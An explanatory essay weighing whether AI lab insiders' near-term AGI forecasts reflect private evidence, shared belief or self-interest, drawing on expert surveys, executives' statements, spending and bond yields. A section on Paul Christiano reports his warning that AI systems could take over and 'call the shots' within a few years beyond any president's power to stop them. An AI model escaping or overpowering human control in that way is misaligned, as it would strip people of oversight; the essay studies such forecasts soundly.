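# Do AI researchers' predictions of near-term artificial general intelligence reflect insider knowledge or shared belief?

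## What the question asks and what would answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all mental work. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he expected it within two to three years, which Kanchwala (2026) calculates as 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In spring 2026, the median answer from experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute has surveyed the panel since June 2025, and its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

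Hassabis's view is common among leaders of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that these leaders place AGI one to four years away. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's first results, had already reported a gap between industry leaders, who gave dates of 2026 to 2029, and a panel that expected a longer wait.

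An insider here is someone who works at a frontier lab or has comparable access to its unreleased models and results. Insiders may expect AGI soon because of what they have seen in those models and results. They may also have joined a lab because they already expected AGI soon, and then worked among people who agreed with them. To judge how much weight to give their predictions, an outsider needs a way to distinguish these explanations.

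Forecasters call a prediction of when AGI will arrive a timeline. A timeline is most useful when it gives probabilities by date, but few public statements do. Hassabis gave a window without a probability. The LEAP figure of 2050 is conditional. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, which is lower than the year alone suggests.

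The usual test of a forecaster is calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, for example, about 70% of them happen. Testing this requires many questions with known answers, but the arrival of AGI is a single event. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts therefore have no track record on AGI itself, however much they know about AI. Researchers can score smaller forecasts, such as those about test results or company revenue, but what the scores imply about AGI forecasts is open to argument.

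### One name, several targets

Part of the disagreement is over what AGI means. OpenAI's charter defines it as a system that works autonomously and can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The LEAP definition is much stricter. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The LEAP question also depends on opinion, because it is about when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

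Suppose that in 2029 a system does better than most people at programming, accounting and legal drafting, but remains worse than a good psychotherapist or trial judge. A reader of the charter could fairly call it AGI. Under the LEAP definition, one weak occupation is enough to rule it out. A running cost ten times that of a human worker would also rule it out, as would a decision by the company to keep the system for internal use. Two forecasters who both expect this future could therefore give dates many years apart if they use different definitions. But the charter's definition could be the harder one to meet if valuable work includes manual labour, which would require capable robots. The charter doesn't specify whether it does, or what "most" means.

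Other definitions widen the range further. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things no one had directly trained them to do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser explains that this reasoning treats generality and intelligence as separate dimensions, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Near the other end, Hassabis uses the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which involves training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity unaided, as Einstein did by 1915.

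Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products and its measurable effects on the economy. AI researchers tend to forecast existence and economists tend to forecast economic effects, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 can both be right.

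Differing definitions do not explain the whole gap, as the two opening figures show. Hassabis's standard requires at least as much ability as LEAP's, yet his date is about twenty years earlier. LEAP's conditions on cost and commercial release might account for a few of those years, but they are unlikely to account for most of them.

### Where AI systems stand in December 2026

The strongest AI models now work as agents. Given a user's goal, they operate a computer, write and run programs, and correct their own mistakes. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they are less dependable on longer tasks. The evaluation group METR tracks this with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and in May a preview of Anthropic's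 Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Such systems are close enough to the standard in OpenAI's charter that people dispute whether they meet it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, on whose test of adaptive reasoning Astra had scored close to the maximum, saw meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The LEAP standard is further off, because success in software, where a computer can often check the answer, does not automatically carry over to every other desk job. Astra may also fall short of Hassabis's standard. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects that people will still find trivial things an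 eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

### Four explanations of short timelines

The explanation most favourable to insiders is that their predictions draw on private information. Staff at a frontier lab see models months before release, along with failed experiments and plans for the next training run. One example is OpenAI's internal experiments on hard mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, discussed them in October 2026 in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026). While such results stay inside a company, its staff have evidence that the public lacks. They lose this advantage once the company publishes the results or its chief executive discusses them publicly.

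Insiders might instead be better at interpreting public evidence. Much of the evidence about AGI is public, including the growth of computing power and how models improve fairly regularly as developers train them with more of it. Someone who has trained models for years may judge these trends more soundly than an economist who encounters them in a survey. That advantage would come from skill, so a university researcher with the same practice would have it too.

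Selection and social influence can produce short timelines even if researchers have neither kind of advantage. People who think AGI is near have the strongest reason to join a company trying to build it, and people who come to doubt it have a reason to leave. Within the company, colleagues repeat the same arguments and treat an early date as the normal view. As a result, agreement among a thousand employees may reflect only a handful of independent judgements.

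The last explanation is self-interest. Short timelines help a lab raise money and hire, increase the value of its shares, and make the work of everyone there more important. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to the arrival of AGI, but no longer does. Brockman now describes AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes to mean a marketing term. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips and is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that AGI "has arrived" with Astra. Self-interest need not involve lying, because people find it easy to believe what benefits them. It also doesn't always favour early dates, since a company that fears regulation has a motive to play progress down.

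These explanations are compatible. An engineer might join a lab because her friends did, hold shares in it, read the public trends well and see an unreleased model that confirms her view. There is some reason to doubt that private information alone explains the predictions, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Their observation is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because their review used public literature and no proprietary material from the labs.

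The origin of a belief affects how much it should sway other people, but it does not settle whether the belief is true. AGI could still arrive in 2029 even if every lab employee had picked up the expectation of AGI by 2029 from a colleague. A belief is evidence to the extent that people would be less likely to hold it if it were false. Suppose an outsider gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and that 90% of lab staff would expect it by then if it were coming, but only 30% if it were not. Learning that a randomly chosen employee expects it should triple the outsider's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a chance of about 43%. If hiring and office talk raised that 30% to 85%, the same discovery would move the outsider only from 20% to about 21%, even if the employee were just as sincere and just as right.

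### What each explanation predicts

No one can observe directly why a person holds a belief, but the explanations lead to different expectations about things that researchers can observe.

| Observation | Private information | Better reading of public evidence | Selection and social influence | Financial or status interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between employers | Lab staff give earlier dates than equally skilled outsiders; the lab with the strongest unreleased models gives the earliest | Skill and practice predict dates; employer adds little | Dates follow each lab's culture, even where models are alike | Dates follow what staff stand to gain |
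| Seniority | Staff with the widest access give the earliest dates, whatever their rank | Technical experience matters more than rank | Rank matters less than closeness to the group that shares the belief | Large shareholders and public spokespeople give the earliest dates, above all in public |
| People who join or leave | Dates move after joining; leavers' advantage fades as their knowledge ages | Little change at either point | Joiners hold early dates beforehand; doubters leave; other leavers drift towards their new colleagues | Dates move when a person gains or gives up a stake |
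| Outsiders given access | They move towards insiders once they see the results | Access alone changes little; practice changes more | A brief, independent look changes little; a long stay among staff changes more | No movement without a stake |
| Accuracy on resolved questions | Insiders do better, mostly on near-term questions about their own lab's work | Insiders do better on public questions too, and skilled outsiders match them | No steady advantage; errors lean the same way | Public forecasts run too early; private ones do better |
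| Patterns of revision | Insiders move first; outsiders follow when results come out | Both move on the same public news, insiders sooner | Insiders move together, after leaders or colleagues do | Revisions cluster around fundraising and launches |

Some of these rows separate the explanations less well than they seem to, and seniority is the weakest. Senior staff usually have wider access, more experience, longer exposure to colleagues and more shares, so each explanation could account for why they predict early dates. Exceptions, such as a junior researcher who sees everything or a senior lawyer who sees little, are more informative.

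If a researcher predicted near-term AGI before joining a lab, the lab may be attracting people who already hold that belief. The researcher may also have read the public evidence well, concluded that AGI was near, and applied for that reason. We can distinguish these explanations only later, when the researcher's forecasts can be scored.

Giving outsiders access to a lab's evidence, but not to its staff, is the closest thing to an experiment. An evaluator who spends three months in the lab's offices picks up the staff's opinions along with the data. A cleaner test would give outsiders a few days with the results and record their forecasts before and after.

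Forecasters' accuracy needs the most careful interpretation. If AI advances quickly for two years, everyone who expected fast progress will be right on dozens of questions at once, but this is closer to one success than to dozens. Questions on which insiders expected less progress than outsiders did are better evidence, because general optimism cannot explain insiders' accuracy on them. Even a real advantage in forecasting may not extend to predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that for crowd forecasts, good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events, and the same is true of insiders' forecasts.

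### The same explanations applied to sceptics

We can also ask where people who expect AGI late or never get their beliefs. Some have private information. A hospital manager, for example, may know why staff abandoned a tool that had passed every test, a reason no lab engineer would learn. Sceptics may also read the public record better, particularly the history of technology. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains in American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, though they add that software spreads far faster than electric motors did.

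Selection also affects sceptics. If researchers who expect AGI soon leave universities for labs, the departments they leave become more doubtful without anyone changing their mind, so outside experts are not a neutral baseline. Social pressure has at times strongly discouraged early dates. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI, recalled to Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase" to their colleagues. Experts may also choose a distant date because it is comfortable. Studies of old predictions have found, on limited data, that people tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked, and 2050 was 24 years away when the LEAP experts named it.

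Sceptics also have interests at stake, though usually smaller ones than a lab's shareholders have. A professor who has spent a career on a rival method loses standing if language models lead to AGI, and a commentator known for doubt could lose their audience by changing their mind. The tests in the table therefore apply to sceptics too. They check whether sceptics' predicted dates for AGI change when they see unreleased results, and whether sceptics predicted the last two years of progress better than the people they doubt.

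## What lab leaders and staff say and do

Most of what outsiders know about insiders' timelines comes from a few chief executives. Their wording shifts from month to month, so the dates of their statements matter.

### Three chief executives and their dates

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, forecasts "powerful AI" rather than AGI. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that he means machines smarter than Nobel Prize winners, which can solve complex mathematical problems, write a great novel and work online with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". Most definitions of AGI are less demanding, yet his dates are among the earliest. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away, but that it "could also be considerably further out". By June he had made the forecast conditional on scaling laws, the regular improvement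 of models as developers train them with more computing power. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these laws had over a decade of evidence behind them, and that powerful AI was likely if they continued "for only a year or two longer".

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he thought the goal was one year away and not ten. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a 90% probability of reaching it within ten years. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He expected AI to do all of a software engineer's job within one or two years. Ninety per cent by 2036 is a much weaker claim than the one in his essay, and he said he was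 claiming less than he believed.

The interview also shows where his belief came from. Amodei said he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that computing power, data and training time matter far more than clever methods. When he first saw language models scale in 2019, he gave the hypothesis roughly even odds. He worked at OpenAI then and saw early results before outsiders did, but OpenAI soon published much of that work. The private part of his case in 2026 concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Other companies had published steady gains from it on mathematics contests, and he said Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks.

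Demis Hassabis uses the term AGI strictly, to mean a system with all the brain's cognitive abilities. In July 2026 he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that it was "probably only a few short years away", but added that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that even the experts disagree. He had been more exact in May, when he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. He had grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, with working AI agents as the visible sign. These statements and his October estimate of two to three years point to nearly the same date, and he gave no probability in any of them beyond "probably".

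Sam Altman's statements are harder to score. In late 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", as quoted in Fortune. Such models could exist without meeting any strict definition of AGI. In July 2026 he claimed that the singularity, a hypothetical point after which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" and said he could make no confident prediction about 2029. The singularity has no agreed threshold, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Because Altman's July and December claims contradict each other, it is safer to read the word as a sign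 of excitement than as a date.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano has given a timeframe for an event more extreme than AGI. He helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, led alignment research at OpenAI, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth. He added that a US president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military, according to a longer quotation in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

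A few days later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He described superintelligence as AI much better than people at almost everything. He thought the risk of a takeover in the same year was nearer to 10% than to 1%. That estimate allows for the possibility that developers take precautions, while the first assumes they do not slow down, so dividing the second by the first does not give the risk of a takeover once superintelligence exists.

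Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he spoke as a private citizen. He said these possibilities had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks". New access to OpenAI's work could explain that, but so could that autumn's public results. A commercial motive explains his statements less well than it would a chief executive's, because he wants the labs to stop work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

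### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is the most prominent joint statement by staff below the chief executives. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create technical methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Anthropic chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

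The signatories make only a narrow claim about progress. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which describes the companies' belief and gives no date. They do not define automation, which could mean models that run experiments unsupervised or models that also decide which experiments are worth running. Nor do they mention AGI, so someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 and AGI in 2045 could honestly sign. They say it is hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, and they warn of a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them.

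That combination of dates is plausible. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that evidence of faster AI research is not evidence of superintelligence soon. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come after AI research speeds up. An AI system might surpass every human AI researcher and still lack data from other fields that takes time to collect. Tadepalli was answering the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that gave a 35–65% chance of AI matching or beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. He thinks the group treats the step from superhuman AI research to superintelligence as one more research milestone, although the two sides disagree about that step.

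Some signatories went further in personal comments. Zhao wrote that frontier labs would soon have AI that beats the most able humans "on almost every metric of intelligence". This is close to a forecast of AGI, but a model can lead on the metrics and still do a job badly. Matthew Rahtz, on the research staff at Google, had spent three years evaluating what models can do and wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock" to him. Stephanie Chan, also on Google's research staff, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions.

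Such surprise counts a little against the idea that staff merely repeat a shared expectation of rapid progress, since people who expected rapid progress should have been prepared for it. It also counts against the idea that insiders see far ahead, and fits best with staff revising their views as results come in. But these are two comments, and employees alarmed by fast progress had a particular reason to sign.

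The total of 1,171 is little help in judging how common any belief is inside the labs, because the signatories chose themselves. If 3,000 employees considered signing, 39% of them did; if 10,000 considered it, 12% did. Decisions to sign or not are also hard to interpret. An engineer who expects AGI next year might not sign because they welcome it, and another might agree with the whole text but not sign because they distrust the US government. A colleague who thinks AGI is far off might sign because tools for slowing down seem a sensible precaution.

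The signatures are also not independent of one another, because a public list with chief scientists near the top makes signing easier for everyone who works for them. Such a list is a good way to create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that others know it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

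### Dissent from people with inside experience

Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta for about a decade and left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. He has long argued that enlarging language models will not produce human-level AI. In his view, a system must first learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. He has still said that human-level AI is possible within about a decade if other methods succeed. His case shows that someone can hold a senior position at a company with enormous computing power and not expect AGI from today's methods. It is weaker evidence about what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic see, because Meta's language models trailed theirs when he left. He also has a stake in doubting language models, since his new company develops the approach he recommends.

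Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who worked at DeepMind for several years, has a different objection. As Patel paraphrased it to Amodei, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use Excel. Amodei conceded that there was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, more than any person encounters. He answered that training does some of what evolution did for people, and that practice on many tasks should produce skills that carry over to tasks outside the training. The main disagreement is over how far those skills carry over, which outsiders can partly test on released models.

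Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI with long-standing access to its technology. In a podcast interview with Patel in February 2025, he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. A month earlier, Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Both executives were familiar with many of the same models, so private information alone cannot easily explain why their views differ. They differ partly in how they define AGI, since Nadella's test measures economic effects rather than what a model can do.

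### Whether the talk is marketing

All three chief executives sell AI, and some of their talk is plainly promotional. In December 2026 Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Amodei estimates the money to be made from AI at "literally trillions of dollars per year", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In his May interview, Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", then admitted that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative". He wanted governments and economists to prepare with more urgency, which is advocacy rather than salesmanship, but advocates also choose phrases for their effect.

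In 2026 lab leaders repeatedly asked for limits on their own products, which they would have little reason to do if they spoke only to sell. In June Amodei proposed a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release, and promised that Anthropic would back its proposals with substantial money. In September, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called the rate of progress a "warning sign" and said, "We need to slow down." In July Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown among the labs. In December Altman said he was not very confident that AI could improve itself without limits and without something going wrong for people, so he wanted limits on how fast and how far self-improvement goes. He found this conclusion difficult as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

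Talk of danger can cost a company money. A US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and by July the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first restricted its GPT-5.6 model to partners whom the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Leaders who tell officials that their products threaten national security can therefore expect officials to act. Amodei also rejects a popular view in the industry that AI needs "better marketing". People who hold it seem to think that warnings like his drive the public away.

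The reply is that warnings are also advertising, because an investor who hears that a model is too dangerous to release freely also hears that it can do remarkable things. Regulation may protect established companies too. Hassabis writes that frontier-lab status under his scheme "would carry significant prestige". But he would exempt models from startups and universities until those models reach the frontier, which weakens the charge that he wants to keep newcomers out.

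The reply is stronger against the form of the requests, because leaders mostly ask for a slowdown that would also bind their competitors, and such a request requires little of them unless somebody grants it. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown might be harder to agree on than the Cold War's nuclear weapons treaties. A lab would give much stronger evidence of sincerity if it halted its own training while its rivals continued, though its leaders could reasonably answer that halting alone would only give someone else the lead.

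The calls for a slowdown make it less likely that leaders privately regard AGI as just a marketing claim, but they are much weaker evidence of when those leaders expect it to arrive. A chief executive who gives AGI by 2030 a 15% chance, and believes it could escape human control, has enough reason to demand regulation honestly. The same executive may prefer to say "a few years away" because "15%" would not get a minister's attention.

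### What spending shows

Companies' spending may be no better than their leaders' words as evidence that they are confident of AGI. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors to expect capital spending of about $200 billion that year. Alphabet planned $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, with data centres and chips as the main reason for the increase. A company can rationally spend this much while thinking AGI unlikely.

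A company could have good financial reasons to spend $100 billion on data centres even if its directors thought AGI unlikely. Suppose the data centres would be worth $1.5 trillion in today's money if AGI arrived, and $60 billion from ordinary AI services if it did not. With a 10% chance of AGI, their expected value is 0.1 × $1,500 billion + 0.9 × $60 billion = $204 billion, about twice the cost. The company would break even at a probability of just under 3%, and fear of losing customers to a competitor would lower that threshold further. If ordinary services were worth $110 billion, the data centres would be worth building even if the directors thought AGI impossible.

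Companies that expect AGI soon may also limit their spending. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue expects two more years of such growth and commits to buying $500 billion of computing power for 2027. If revenue only triples each year, it will reach $90 billion, and the company will go bankrupt even if AGI arrives in 2028. *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a set of notes on the interview, reports that Amodei defends Anthropic's caution this way. The argument is sound, but it is also convenient for him, because it makes almost any level of spending compatible with his forecast. An outsider therefore cannot tell from capital spending whether a company's leaders give AGI in the next few years a 10% chance or a 90% chance.

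### Shares and personal bets

Employees' decisions to sell or keep their shares are equally hard to interpret. Reuters reported that in October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion, although the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. Staff may have kept shares because they expected AGI or simply higher revenue, and may have sold because they had doubts or wanted the cash. Even a firm believer in AGI might prefer to sell, because AGI could lead to nationalisation or catastrophe as well as to enormous profits. Large holdings may also bias their owners' judgement.

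A few former insiders have bet more publicly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI until 2024, wrote that year that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He then founded an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. The fund has invested in companies that supply AI developers with chips and electricity, so it can profit from a construction boom whether or not AGI follows.

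At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy post at OpenAI, made a bet with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The loser gives money to charity, $20,000 if it is Brundage and $2,000 if it is Marcus. Judged by the money alone, Brundage should accept these terms only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But the publicity may be worth more to both men than the stakes, so the odds are only a loose measure of his confidence. His former colleagues also may not share his views.

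### What interest rates show

Bets on AGI also have the problem that someone who expects it to bring either great wealth or death has little use for winnings afterwards. The natural bet for such a person is to borrow now, spend the money, and repay it when it matters less. If enough people did so, interest rates would rise. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2024) uses this idea to test what financial markets expect. It defines transformative AI as AI that either speeds up economic growth enormously or causes human extinction. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, which should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

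A standard equation in economics expresses the argument:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 26% a year, enough to multiply consumption by ten in a decade, the rate would be about 27%. Economists have disputed whether growth expectations affect rates in practice. Chow and his co-authors used survey data from many countries and found that higher expected growth leads to higher long-term real rates.

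Uncertainty makes the signal much weaker. Suppose investors assign probability p to consumption rising tenfold in ten years, and otherwise expect 2% annual growth. An extra dollar in ten years is worth about an eighth as much to them if consumption has risen tenfold as it is under 2% growth. With θ still at 1, the ten-year real yield rises by −ln(1 − 0.878p) ÷ 10, which gives the following results.

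| Chance investors give to tenfold consumption in ten years | Rise in ten-year real yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 |
| 90% | 15.6 |

Ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds yielded about −1% at the end of 2021 and about 1.9% in January 2026. Most of that rise came in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Expectations about AI therefore probably don't explain most of it, though its size resembles the second row of the table. From the end of 2022 to January 2026 the yield rose by less than half a point, so investors as a group did not think explosive growth likely within ten years. It is impossible to say whether they gave it a 2% or a 10% chance, because government deficits, central banks and ageing populations can easily move yields by a point.

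Interest rates offer a cruder check on the warnings of autumn 2026. Investors who shared Christiano's estimate of a 10% risk of a takeover within a year, and who expected a takeover to kill them, would demand about ten extra percentage points of interest on a one-year loan. US Treasury bills paid far less than that in 2026.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Under the same model, yields would have risen if each release had convinced investors that AGI was closer.

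This reading of yields faces several objections. The equation treats society as one average consumer. If AI enriches the owners of companies while employees fear for their jobs, the employees may save more, which would push rates down. AGI could also exist inside a lab for years before it raised anyone's consumption. And a trader who bets on higher rates must pay to hold that position until others agree, and may run out of money first.

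Bond prices also mostly reflect what outsiders think. The savings of a few thousand lab employees cannot move the roughly $30 trillion market for US government debt. If their timelines rest on results that only they have seen, yields could stay low until the companies publish those results. Low yields are harder to reconcile with the claim that public evidence already makes AGI by 2030 likely. Banks and hedge funds can read that evidence, can hire people who have trained models, and would make a lot of money by acting on it before their competitors.

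## What surveys of AI researchers find

Surveys reach many AI researchers who never sign open letters or appear on podcasts, and the researchers' answers are easier to interpret than bond yields. On average, these researchers expect AGI much later than lab leaders do, but their dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one survey, two questions about nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart, about three times the gap between Hassabis's date and the LEAP median.

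### The LEAP panel's dates

The 2050 figure is the middle of a wide range and comes from LEAP's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Assuming that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, experts gave a 25% chance of that agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the panel agrees before 2100 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which are easier to compare with a lab leader's forecast.

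| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chances are approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different experts. They still show wide disagreement. A typical LEAP expert gives AGI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039, about ten years after Hassabis expects it.

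Part of the delay may come from the vote. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040, but thinks most colleagues will take three years to accept it, should answer 2043. The institute's results also contain two definitions. The main text has the strict version, but a footnote describes a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote compares AI with better workers than the main text does, but it allows weak performance in some occupations and sets no limit on cost, so a system could meet the footnote's definition and fail the main text's.

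A median is also a poor measure of how many panelists agree with the labs. If 40% of a panel expected AGI in 2030 and the other 60% gave dates spread evenly between 2045 and 2075, the median would still be 2050. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with one another.

The institute asked the same questions of superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and their median date was 2047. If knowledge of AI were enough to make people expect AGI soon, the experts should have given earlier dates than the superforecasters, but their median date was three years later. This is a weak test of whether lab researchers read the public evidence better, because the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers who have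 never trained a large model. The two groups' forecasts also aren't independent, because both groups rely on much of the same published material.

The panel's other answers help show where it disagrees with the labs. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success on METR's benchmark. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, and members of the public by 2037. A typical expert therefore expects about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AGI. People who expect AGI soon tend to think this interval will be short, because AI that can program for a day could speed up AI research. Experts and insiders could therefore agree about the next two years of progress in software and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

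A late date for AGI also doesn't mean that experts expect AI to have little effect. The institute asked panelists to place AI in 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The last two figures add up to 35%, compared with a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% is a median, and a few very high answers raise an average more than a median. But it suggests that some experts think AI could be as important as agriculture and still fail the panel's test for AGI.

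The panelists answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so their predicted dates don't reflect that autumn's results. The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

### Vote shares and probabilities

An earlier LEAP question seemed to measure more directly how seriously experts take the labs' picture of the near future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the panel, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post announcing the results, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23%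 chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

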